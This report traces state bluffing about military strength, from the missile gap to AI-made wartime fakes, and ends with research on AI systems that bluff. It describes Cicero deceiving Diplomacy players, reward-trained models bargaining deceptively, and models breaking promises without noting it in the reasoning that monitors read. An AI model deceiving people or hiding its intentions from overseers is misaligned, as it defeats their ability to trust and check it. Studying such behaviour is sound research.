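The United States kept building missiles after it learned that the missile gap was false. Gilpatric announced in the same speech that the government had sped up deliveries of Polaris submarines and expanded production capacity for the Minuteman ICBM. The Air Force first wanted several thousand Minutemen and later asked for 2,000. McNamara recommended 1,000, and the Air Force lobbied hard against him. Even 1,000 was about eleven times the number of ICBM launchers the Soviet Union had in mid-1963.

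Khrushchev's boasts helped to create the alarm that led Congress and two presidents to pay for these programs. There were other causes too. Gilpatric thought the Air Force was afraid of falling behind the Navy, and the September estimate still predicted rapid Soviet growth. Exaggeration of the Luftwaffe's strength in the 1930s had similarly helped to produce a military buildup by the other side.

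In 1962 Khrushchev tried to close the real gap by sending missiles to Cuba. He was short of intercontinental missiles but had plenty of medium-range ones, which could reach American cities from there. CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba*, a reconstruction using information available through 1963, treats the effect on the balance of power as by far the plan's most important attraction. It calculates that 40 launchers on the island would have increased Soviet missile strength against the United States by more than 60 percent. The Soviet Union actually had only 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962, so the launchers in Cuba would have more than doubled its strength. They would also have been ready much sooner than new ICBMs.

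The Gilpatric speech's influence on this decision is disputed. Some argue that the speech ended the bluff Khrushchev had used as a cheap substitute for a large ICBM force, so he needed real missiles within range. The CIA study offers some support for this, noting that American officials kept expressing confidence in their superiority in the spring of 1962 and that Khrushchev complained publicly that the West was acting from "positions of strength". But he had known about his inferiority all along, and the American build-up would have made it worse even without the speech. The study also lists other attractions, including leverage over Berlin, an answer to Chinese criticism and the protection of Cuba, which Khrushchev himself later gave as his main reason. The study acknowledges that almost every question about Soviet motives allowed more than one opinion.

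American officials also disagreed about the military value of the missiles. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Gilpatric considered them an important tactical step that would complicate matters in NATO and Berlin, rather than a major strategic move. Exposing the bluff probably contributed to the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba by making Soviet weakness public, but the weakness itself was the stronger motive.

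After years of claiming missiles he did not have, Khrushchev secretly placed real ones in Cuba. A U-2 photographed them on 14 October 1962. Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days after he learned of it, while he chose a response, and then announced it on television together with a naval blockade. His ambassador showed the photographs at the United Nations, so this time the government revealed its evidence as well as its conclusion. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

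Penkovsky's warning about the longer term also proved correct. According to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American analysts in the 1960s did not recognize how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile numbers. After overestimating the Soviet missile force when it barely existed, they underestimated its growth.

### A missile identified in five days

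On March 24, 2022, North Korea launched a missile that climbed to about 6,200 kilometers and came down in the sea west of Japan. State media called it the Hwasong-17, a huge new ICBM, and released a video of Kim Jong Un directing the launch. Outsiders challenged the claim within days.

On 29 March South Korea's defense ministry told lawmakers that the missile was probably a Hwasong-15, a smaller type that North Korea had first flown in 2017. The shadows in the video pointed to a morning launch, but the missile had gone up in mid-afternoon, and the sky in the video was clearer than it had been that day. The ministry added that the engines had burned for about as long as a Hwasong-15's. Outside analysts who compared the footage with satellite images had raised similar doubts. They suspected that North Korea had used footage from another day, perhaps 16 March, when a missile had exploded soon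 after launch in view of Pyongyang residents. The ministry thought North Korea's government wanted to reassure those residents.

The South Korean case was strong but did not convince everyone. Either a Hwasong-15 with a light payload or the newer Hwasong-17 could have flown that high, and Japan's government continued to describe the missile as a Hwasong-17.

Seoul had much less to lose by speaking than Eisenhower did. Most of the public evidence against North Korea's claim came from the video it had broadcast to make that claim more convincing. Anyone could measure a shadow in the video, so Seoul gave away few secrets by explaining its method.

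The disclosure changed little militarily. Whichever type it was, the missile had flown higher than any earlier North Korean missile, and on a flatter path it could probably have reached the United States. The claim exaggerated North Korea's progress with one design, the Hwasong-17. In November 2022 North Korea launched a missile that most analysts accepted as a real Hwasong-17.

### Iraq's unbelieved denials

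Iraq before 2003 is an unusual case because its government officially denied having the weapons that others feared. After losing the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear programs under United Nations inspection. That summer it secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons without keeping full records. It later admitted this but could not prove how much it had destroyed. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over many documents and admitted more about its biological weapons, which confirmed that its earlier declarations had been false.

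Charles Duelfer led the American-run Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction after the invasion of March 2003 and found no stockpiles beyond old, leftover munitions. In his 2004 report, he concluded that Saddam had wanted to end the sanctions by appearing to cooperate, while leaving enough doubt about his weapons to deter Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988. On this reading, Iraq was making a capability bluff without ever openly claiming to have the weapons. Saddam hinted at the claim in a speech in June 2000, when he said that Iraq would not give up its weapons while its neighbors kept theirs. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. His own generals were deceived too, and Duelfer reports that some were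 shocked when Saddam told them, about three months before the invasion, that Iraq had no such weapons.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputes this account in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), which draws on captured Iraqi records. She argues that Iraq was trapped by its early lies and that Saddam was not deliberately cultivating doubt. Revealing more would prove that Iraq had cheated and give Washington a reason to keep the sanctions, while revealing less would lead inspectors to assume that it was still hiding weapons. The regime also had trouble controlling its officials. Those who had spent years concealing things were afraid to admit it, and some kept obstructing inspectors when the leadership wanted to show that Iraq had disarmed.

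Her evidence is better on the main point, because the records date from the time, whereas Saddam gave his explanation later, in prison. Having lost his country, he might well have preferred to claim a calculated deterrent than to admit he had failed to make his subordinates obey. Fear of Iran could still have made him less eager to give inspectors full access, and he might not have put that in a written order. But deliberate ambiguity was probably a smaller cause of the doubt than Duelfer thought.

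In either case, the doubt was disastrous for Iraq. Saddam's supposed weapons gave the United States a reason to attack before they became more dangerous, whereas Khrushchev's supposed missiles had made an American attack look suicidal. In October 2002 American intelligence judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. That December Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages denying that it had any, and American officials treated the gaps in it as further evidence of concealment. United Nations inspectors made about 700 inspections over the winter and found no stockpiles. They asked for more time, but the invasion began on 20 March 2003.

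## Producing and checking false evidence of strength with AI

The analysts who doubted North Korea's missile video in 2022 measured shadows in real camera footage. AI tools can now make a launch video from a written description, and a careful forger can get the shadows right. But South Korea and Japan had also tracked the missile's flight, and a fake video would have given them nothing to track.

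A forgery is most likely to fool people who see only one kind of evidence. A government with its own satellites gets images directly from them, so a forger has to hack the system or place decoys on the ground for them to photograph. A newspaper reader may see only a single image. Small states, political parties and army officers are in between, since they depend on commercial satellite images, allies, the press and each other.

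### What AI can fake

| Evidence | What AI can help fake | What AI cannot supply | What could expose the fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Pictures of bases, vehicles or bomb damage | Objects on the ground | Another satellite's picture of the same place |
| Video and sound | A launch, a parade or a commander's speech | Traces of the event on other people's instruments | Other cameras, radar, the commander in person |
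| Intercepted signals | Messages, voices and radar signatures | Transmitters in the right places | Direction-finding, pictures of those places |
| Human sources | Documents, online identities, consistent reports | A trusted person with real access | Meetings in person, other agents |
| Ship tracking | Plausible routes for any vessel | A ship on the water | Radar satellites, port webcams |
| Aircraft tracking | Plausible flights | A plane in the air | Air-defense radar, people at the airfield |

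AI probably saves a forger the most work in faking signals for the enemy to intercept. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) describes how generative AI can imitate messages and voices and create false radar, sound and heat signatures, some meant to fool other machines. A language model could now write all the radio traffic of a phantom army group like FUSAG, but somebody would still have to transmit it from the right places. Before a Ukrainian attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recorded Ukrainian voices (Ryan and Singer, *The Future of Deception in War*, 2025). Software could have made the voices, but drones would still have had to deliver the speakers.

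Human sources are harder to replace. AI could easily have written the reports of Garbo's imaginary sub-agents and kept their stories consistent, but it could not have replaced the trust he had built with the Germans over years. A forger might do better to deceive a real agent with false documents, which the agent would then report sincerely.

### Warships that were not there

On 4 and 5 February 2021, public tracking websites showed nine Swedish navy ships apparently on maneuvers in the Baltic. The navy said they had not been there. The positions seemed to come from the automatic identification system (AIS), the radio broadcasts that ships use to avoid collisions. In Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, the data analyst Bjorn Bergman describes finding a pattern specific to the false messages and searching a worldwide database for it. He found it in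 the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels, most of them American or European, between August 2020 and July 2021.

Bergman could compare 15 of these tracks with satellite images taken at the same time, and none of the ships was where its track put it. On 17 September 2020, for example, AIS showed the British aircraft carrier *Queen Elizabeth* and five other large warships about 20 miles off Ireland. A satellite image from that day shows none of them, and photographs showed them in port elsewhere.

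Nobody has identified the forger. Bergman suspects the forger used a simulation program like one that had put imaginary racing yachts on the same websites. There is no sign that AI was involved. Engadget reported that analysts saw signs of a single culprit, possibly Russia, since almost all the ships belonged to European or NATO countries. However, suspected false tracks also showed two Russian warships in Ukrainian and Polish waters.

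On 18 and 19 June 2021, a false track showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* sailing from Odessa to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while a live webcam showed the ship at its dock in Odessa. The Danish naval analyst Anders Puck Nielsen told Euronews (2021) that he suspected the track was a message to the crew that "we're ready for you". On 23 June the *Defender* did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russian forces said they fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. The ship was broadcasting its true position that day, so a false track would have been harder to pass off as evidence of an attack.

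These forgeries were of provocations, but a forger could use the same method to fake the presence of a fleet. Anyone who checked would soon discover the fake. The European radar satellite that Bergman used can detect large ships through cloud and covers any given place in Europe about every other day, so a forger who knew its schedule might avoid detection for a day or two.

### Fakes from three wars

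India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after a terrorist attack that India blamed on Pakistan. On 8 May a fake video appeared in which Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, seemed to admit the loss of two JF-17 fighters. Alt News' *News outlets first publish, then delete reports based on fake video* traced the footage to a December 2024 press conference and found that someone had added an AI-generated voice. An account that follows military news flagged the video the same day, according to The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*. One Indian television channel still broadcast part of it, and the *Times of India* and two other newspapers ran stories that they later rewrote or took down.

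Cruder fakes spread at least as widely in that war. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), from a London institute that studies extremism and disinformation, traces a false claim that the port of Karachi was in ashes. The original post had 2 million views, and another user's post, which illustrated the claim with footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia, had 2.9 million. At least ten Indian news channels repeated the story. A Pakistani government account also posted a threat to India using a clip from the video game Arma 3, and a correction by users appeared more than 20 hours later.

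Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Factnameh's *The First AI War*, by Iranian fact-checkers based in Canada, reports that AI fakes spread soon after Iran fired back. The *Tehran Times*, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted a video of a ruined Tel Aviv that came from a TikTok account specializing in imaginary destruction. State television showed the supposed wreck of an Israeli F-35 fighter surrounded by untouched grass. Iranian officials and media kept claiming that Iran had shot down F-35s until state television withdrew the claim on 10 July and blamed it on a "Zionist psychological operation".

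After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, forgers made fake satellite images. The *Tehran Times* posted pictures supposedly showing an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian strike. The base was actually in Bahrain, and *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that the same cars were in the same places in both pictures. Iran had attacked that base, however, and *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (DW, 2026) notes that genuine satellite pictures show damage there, so the newspaper's false evidence supported a claim that was close to the truth.

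Another image seemed to show a successful deception, in which American jets had bombed decoy aircraft painted on the ground. Islam, in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*, found that the image was a forgery made with Google's AI tools.

| Fake | Who made or spread it | Reach | How long it lasted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry's admission, 8 May 2025 | Maker unknown | 825,000 views for the top post | Flagged the same day | ISD, The Express Tribune |
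| Downed F-35s, June 2025 | Iranian officials and state media | Aired on state television | About four weeks | Factnameh |
| Radar "in Qatar", 2026 | *Tehran Times* | Over 950,000 views for one post | Exposed by 9 March | DW, Chopra |
| Painted jets, 6 March 2026 | Maker unknown | Several social networks | Exposed within three days | Islam, Chopra |

Many people who made fakes of the 2026 Iran war did so to earn money rather than to help a side win. Copeland, in *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech*, found fakes with hundreds of millions of views in total and described creators who profit from that traffic.

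Most of these fakes invented damage to the enemy, which is a poor way to coerce that enemy because it can check its own losses, as Israel could by counting its F-35s. Such claims can still impress people at home, or neighbors deciding which side to support. A more direct case of fabricated strength was a June 2025 rumor that Pakistan had sent Iran 750 ballistic missiles. Videos supporting the rumor showed AI-generated trucks, some without drivers. Israel could not disprove it by counting its own equipment, but 750 missiles would have needed a very large convoy, which satellites could have detected.

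### What governments believed

No public record shows that any of these fakes changed a government's estimate of an enemy's forces. Governments seldom admit such mistakes at the time, so there may be undisclosed cases. The known cases in which a fake reached officials are less serious.

In March 2026 President Donald Trump described footage of the American aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* on fire. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026), he said he had checked with a general, who confirmed that nothing had hit the ship. Duke (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire*, traced one such clip to the video game Arma 3 and found that it had been online since June 2025, though Trump may have seen a different clip. Trump could settle the matter by asking a general because the ship was American. A Gulf ruler wondering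 whether the United States could still protect him would have had to take Washington's word that the ship was undamaged or find a picture of it.

On 15 May 2025 Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that Britain's *Daily Telegraph* had called Pakistan's air force the "undisputed king of the skies". Geo Fact Check's *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force* found that the newspaper never printed the article, and that the supposed front page misspelled "Air Force" as "Aur Force". The forgery probably did not change Dar's mind, because he already believed that Pakistan's air force had won.

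Indonesia's purchase of Chinese fighters is the closest example of false evidence influencing a government decision. After the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, China ran a campaign to discredit the French Rafale fighter and promote its own J-10. The Indonesian defense ministry said it would consider reports of the J-10's performance, and in October the government confirmed that it would buy 42. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) says that some of those reports may have come from the Chinese campaign. But Indonesia also had a real reason to be impressed. Arab News' *China ran campaign to discredit French Rafale fighter after India-Pakistan conflict* reports that a Pakistani J-10 had shot down at least one Rafale. Indonesia also did not give up its Rafales.

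The commission first told Congress that China spread AI-generated images of wreckage. China's foreign ministry called the report false. The commission's later correction mentions only mislabeled photographs and video game clips. Like Trump with the carrier, the commission may have been too quick to blame AI for fakery that didn't require it.

### Hiding an army and inventing one

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI will help deceivers more than the analysts trying to detect them. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, propose "fog of war machines", automated planners that would use decoys, false signals and carefully placed real equipment to make an enemy's sensor data hard to interpret. The deceiver knows its own forces and can model them in detail, while the enemy has to work from incomplete and possibly false data. The deceiver can also mix false signals into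 its real ones, so the enemy never collects clean examples to compare with the fakes.

Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) adds an argument from computer science, which Lin explains in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025). More sensors rule out some false pictures of the battlefield, but they also make it harder to compute the right one. Suppose three sensors each detect ten vehicles, and an analyst has to work out which detections belong to the same vehicle. There are 10! × 10!, or about 13 trillion, ways to match them. Adding ten decoys raises the number to about 6 × 10³⁶. Good software does not have to try every match, but no known method is fast in every case.

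Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), a RAND team that includes Geist, develop the idea further. According to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, their deception software would direct swarms of decoys, generate false radio traffic and move real troops when no satellite is overhead.

Other scholars expect sensors to defeat concealment and decoys. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, notes that in 1991 American forces had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), by the former arms control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller, warns that sensors everywhere, combined with automated analysis,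 are making even retaliatory nuclear forces vulnerable. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, thinks that AI analysis of satellite images could locate most missile launchers a country dispersed in a crisis. He grants that the defender could build decoys and tunnels fairly quickly, but an attacker with better AI might counter them faster.

Lin, who admires Geist's book, sees two limits to its mathematical argument. The argument applies to the worst possible battlefield, which a commander may never face. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and is often much easier to compute. But he thinks it absurd to assume that states would do nothing while their forces became easy to find. That seems right, and it makes a lasting victory for either side unlikely.

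This debate is mostly about hiding real forces, which is a different problem from inventing them. Ryan and Singer distinguish deception that increases an enemy's uncertainty from deception that makes the enemy confident of something false. A missile crew in hiding needs only the first, since an enemy that sees 50 possible launchers and cannot tell which are real may not dare to attack. A state that wants others to believe in an army it does not have usually needs the second, and each additional sensor could expose the deception. If an invented division had a 70 percent chance of passing each of five independent checks, it would pass all five about 17 percent of the time.

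RAND has also found that using specially designed patterns to hide objects from image-recognition software is hard in practice, and that combining different kinds of sensors makes it harder. Combining sensors should also help expose fake objects. An inflatable tank may look right in a photograph, but it also has to give off heat, reflect radar and leave tracks when it moves. A bluffer can add these features, but the more realistic the decoy, the less money it saves compared with a real tank.

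Uncertainty can still help a bluffer who claims to have hidden weapons, as Khrushchev did. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its enemy has secret missile bases, and then searches and finds nothing. If the search would have found real bases 95 percent of the time, the chance that they exist falls to about 5 percent. If decoys and jamming cut the search's success rate to 50 percent, the chance falls only to 33 percent, and the government cannot safely ignore the claim even though the bluffer has not shown anyone a missile.

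Geist's machines would make it easier to claim an arsenal that nobody can see, but displays of weapons would impress people less. Geist and Blumenthal expect states to suspect that even honest efforts at openness are high-tech Potemkin villages. A state with real divisions would then find it harder to threaten others with them.

### How well people and machines spot fakes

People are bad at recognizing synthetic media by looking at it. Diel and colleagues (2024) found in a meta-analysis of 56 papers, with about 86,000 participants, that people judged correctly about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Image and video generators have improved much since then, so the figure is unlikely to be higher now. Fake satellite pictures may be even harder to recognize, because few people know what a real fire looks like from orbit.

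The accuracy of detection software varies. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a test built from fakes that circulated on social media in 2024, found that freely available detectors did far worse on them than on older academic collections. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. In the wartime cases, software gave a 98 percent probability that the F-35 wreck was AI-generated, but only 73 percent for a picture of burning oil fields in Qatar that had a visible Google Gemini watermark. A detector rated the sound in Chaudhry's video 99 percent likely to be AI-generated and the pictures only 3 percent, which is consistent with a new voice over old footage.

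Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when an office handles mostly genuine material. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 percent of real images. If the office receives 1,000 images, 50 of them fake, the detector will flag 45 fakes and 95 real images, so about two in three flags will be wrong.

Fact-checkers therefore relied more on where an image came from. They found the original of the radar picture on Google's maps, and AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that the fake contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output. Such a watermark is good evidence of AI, but its absence proves little because a government can use a model that does not add one. A digital signature from a camera or satellite company can show who took a picture and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether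 the tanks in it are real.

Checking a suspect image also depends on having genuine ones to compare it with. When fakes of a burning terminal appeared during a militant attack on the airport at Niamey, in Niger, the satellite company Vantor disproved them with its own pictures. But during the 2026 war, many such companies restricted public access to sharp images of the region to prevent their use for targeting. Independent analysts lost some of their best evidence as the number of fakes rose. Impostors also opened accounts that imitated open-source investigators, including one that used the logo of MizarVision, a satellite-analysis company in Shanghai.

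Some people asked chatbots instead, with poor results. *AI on the frontlines*, an article from the EBU, Europe's association of public broadcasters, reports that the chatbot Grok misidentified a genuine photograph of a bombed Iranian school as an old picture from Kabul for hours. It also describes a video from Benjamin Netanyahu's official account that urged Iranians, in Farsi, to overthrow their government. The Israeli prime minister does not speak Farsi, and the voice was AI-generated, but the message was his. A detector could correctly flag the voice as AI-generated and still lead a listener to conclude, wrongly, that Israel had not sent the message.

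The belief that anything may be fake also gives people an excuse to reject true evidence. On 15 March 2026, Trump said that Iran's "kamikaze boats" did not exist and accused Iran of inventing them with AI. *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* (Cai, 2026) reports that Reuters had verified images of explosive-laden Iranian boats apparently attacking two tankers and that at least one crew member was killed. Nothing suggests that the US Navy stopped believing in the boats, but a leader who dismisses real weapons as fakes may take risks he would otherwise avoid, which makes even a true deterrent threat less effective.

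### A few hours may be enough

The wartime fakes of 2025 and 2026 mostly failed within days, so they would be useless for a deception like Fortitude, which had to last for weeks. But similar fakes could still influence a decision made within hours. In Berlin in March 1939, Emil Hácha had only a few hours to decide whether his country would resist. The Germans could have used a forged video to support Hitler's claim that they had already crushed resistance at one barracks, and Hácha would not have had time to wait for satellite images or a fact-check.

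Ryan and Singer note that American military doctrine requires planners to time a deception to the enemy's process of collecting information and making decisions. Garbo's message of 9 June 1944 reached Hitler about 20 hours after its transmission ended, which was still in time. A video now reaches an army officer's phone in seconds, while its correction may take a day. Under NATO doctrine, the target must also be able to verify the story in the time available. This limits what a sudden forgery can achieve, because a cautious officer who cannot confirm it may do nothing, although the plotters of a coup may need only that the army does not act.

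A coup also differs from a missile bluff because belief in the plotters' strength can make it real. Khrushchev could not get more missiles by persuading Americans that he had them. But suppose plotters with one battalion release a fake video in which the army's chief of staff announces that he has joined them. If other commanders believe it, they may join too, adding their own troops to the coup, or keep their troops in barracks. By the time the chief of staff denies it, those who joined have committed treason and have good reason to want the coup to succeed.

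The quickest defense against a fake video of a leader is for the leader to appear in a real one. On 16 March 2022, hackers used a Ukrainian television station's website to post a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. He responded the same day with a video of his own. The fake was crude, and his government had warned two weeks earlier that one might come. Zelensky could have rebutted a better fake the same way, because he was free and could reach his troops. Plotters would need some real force to prevent such a response, because they would first have to detain the leader or cut his communications.

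President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018 and was recovering in Morocco when his government released a video of his New Year's address. He looked stiff, and some of his opponents called the video a deepfake, though later forensic analysis found no evidence of this. On 7 January 2019 a small group of soldiers seized the national radio station in Libreville and said the address had increased their doubts about his ability to govern. They called on the rest of the army to join them, but it did not, and loyal forces retook the station within hours.

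## How well AI systems bluff in games and simulated crises

Bluffing well depends partly on choosing when to bluff and how often. Computer programs have done this better than top human poker players since January 2017, when Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It won about $1.77 million in play-money chips over 120,000 hands.

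### How a program learns to bluff

Libratus learned to bluff at poker without being told to. Its designers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, gave it the rules and had it play a simplified form of the game against itself. The program repeatedly estimated what it would have won with the actions it had passed up, kept running totals, and chose the more profitable actions more often.

This process leads the program to bluff. Suppose one copy bets only when it holds strong cards. The other copy does best to fold to almost every bet, so the strong cards win very little. But a bet with weak cards now usually takes the pot, so the first copy starts bluffing. The second copy responds by calling more often, which makes bluffs less profitable but lets strong hands win more. Over many hands, the average play of the two copies approaches an equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its strategy.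 As with the weak challengers who could bluff one time in five, the equilibrium rate of bluffing leaves the opponent no better off calling than folding.

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, did the same in six-player games, where an equilibrium strategy is no longer guaranteed to avoid losses. In 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won about five big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hundred hands.

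Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, depends on persuading other players through talk, which these poker matches did not involve. Seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and they can break any agreement. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. It scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

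In Cicero, Meta's AI for playing Diplomacy, one part predicted the other players' moves and chose its own, and a language model then wrote messages to fit the plan. Meta designed it to be largely honest, meaning that its messages should match what it intended when it sent them. Peter Park and other researchers later pointed to games in which it deceived people anyway. Playing France, it agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised England protection there. It deceived England about its intentions rather than its strength, since every player in Diplomacy can see all the armies and fleets on the board.

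### Why language models are less reliable bluffers

Today's general-purpose language models learned about poker mainly from text. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) explains that this is a poor way to learn bluffing because written advice usually explains one hand, whereas an equilibrium sets how often to bet across all the hands a player might hold. A model can therefore give a sensible reason for each bluff and still bluff far too often.

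*GENSTRAT* (2026) tested ten models on 27 games for which a computer can calculate the exact equilibrium. One model made an equilibrium move almost every time and played as well as the equilibrium strategy, as far as the researchers could measure. But when they gave each model the same prompt ten times at points where it should have varied its move, none mixed its moves in the right proportions.

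*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that several models make a related error in asymmetric matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, the other if they differ, and one of the winning outcomes pays extra. In equilibrium, a player's own bonus should not affect how often that player chooses heads, because those odds are set so that the opponent does equally well with either choice. The models responded to their own payoffs anyway, as people do in experiments, and showing them their past choices did not correct the error. A bluffer with this habit would bluff more when it had more to gain, and an observant target could learn to distrust it at those times. An enemy with access to the same model could also study its habits in advance. A random number generator would help, but only if the model knew the right odds.

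Models may also fail to account for bluffs. In Liar's Poker, players hold hidden digits and bid on how many times a given digit appears across all hands. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that Solly, a program trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding actions that lead to success), won 55 percent of 1,000 hands against OpenAI's o3. The OpenAI model calculated the odds for the digits it couldn't see, generally without allowing for bluffs. Newer models did better than older ones when given guidance from Solly's strategy.

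Training language models to succeed at a task can make them deceptive, even if no one tells them to deceive. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had models bargain when each side knew things the other did not. Rewarding them for good bargains produced deceptive strategies across several training setups.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often nine models broke promises. They assigned each model a public announcement of its next move in a game with three to five players, then had it choose its real move privately. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of scenarios. Because the models didn't choose what to announce, this is weaker evidence of bluffing than if they had made up the false promises themselves.

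Most of the models that broke promises did not mention doing so in their written reasoning. This is a problem for tests that use such reasoning to identify bluffs. *Poker Arena* (2026), for example, has a second model read a player's reasoning to tell a deliberate bluff from a bad bet, because the two look identical in a record of the game. If a player bluffed without writing down its intention, the bluff would look like a bad bet.

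### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed test of how AI systems bluff in a simulated international crisis. Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play two-sided games in which each side led a fictional nuclear power. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three.

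On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action (the signal) and privately chose its real action. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to nuclear war. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Otherwise the game ended after 40 turns, or after 12 to 20 in scenarios with a deadline.

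Payne gave every option a number that the models could not see, and counted an action as matching its signal if their numbers were within 50 points of each other. A bluff in the usual sense is an action with a number well below its signal's.

| Model | Matched its signal | Did more than it announced | Did less than it announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
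| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude's most notable deception was to understate what it would do, the opposite of a bluff. When it chose actions in the middle range, including the first nuclear threats, it took stronger action than it had signaled 70 percent of the time and weaker action only 3 percent of the time. This resembles China's concealment of its army in Korea in 1950 more than Khrushchev's boasts.

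At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time, which Payne interprets as deliberate trust-building. The scoring may explain part of this. All the non-nuclear options that the models chose lie between 0 and 100, so a state that announced limited sanctions and then launched air strikes would count as honest. Most neighboring nuclear options are more than 50 points apart, so going one step further than announced would usually count as deception.

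It is also unclear how much a false signal could achieve. One passage in the paper describes signals as communication within the turn, but another describes each side as seeing the other's signal only on the next turn, alongside the action actually taken. If the second description is right, a signal could not mislead an opponent about the current move and could only affect the sender's reputation and convey threats about later turns.

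Threats seldom made an opponent back down. The opponent acted more mildly on its next turn after 27 percent of the 285 conditional threats, and some of those opponents might have eased off anyway. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action they chose was returning all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or 6.9 percent of all choices. By contrast, real states complied fully with 41 percent of the threats on Sechser's list. Bluffs could win little from opponents that never conceded, although the rules awarded territory for making a nuclear threat whether or not the opponent believed it.

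In 95 percent of the games, at least one side chose an option at or above "limited nuclear use". That figure may overstate how often nuclear weapons were used, because two of the six options in that range are only threats. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the same percentage to signals and threats rather than to nuclear use.

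Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two a random "accident" turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted online, objects that these accidents could only make actions more aggressive. Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games.

One of those accidents ended the game that Payne presents as GPT-5.2's most striking deception. For 18 turns the model had mostly acted with restraint, at one point announcing a nuclear threat but making only a conventional attack. Gemini concluded that its opponent was bluffing. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 announced and chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which the accident then made worse. Gemini had dismissed a true threat because earlier ones had been empty. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned the deception.

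### Results that change with the question

In games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four that had no deadline but won six of the eight that had one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a similar border crisis between two nuclear powers. The AI players set their own goals and wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was instead told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The study ran each version only a few times and differed from Payne's game in two features, so it was not a strict replication. Still, the results suggest that the rules of Payne's game may explain much of its high rates of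 escalation.

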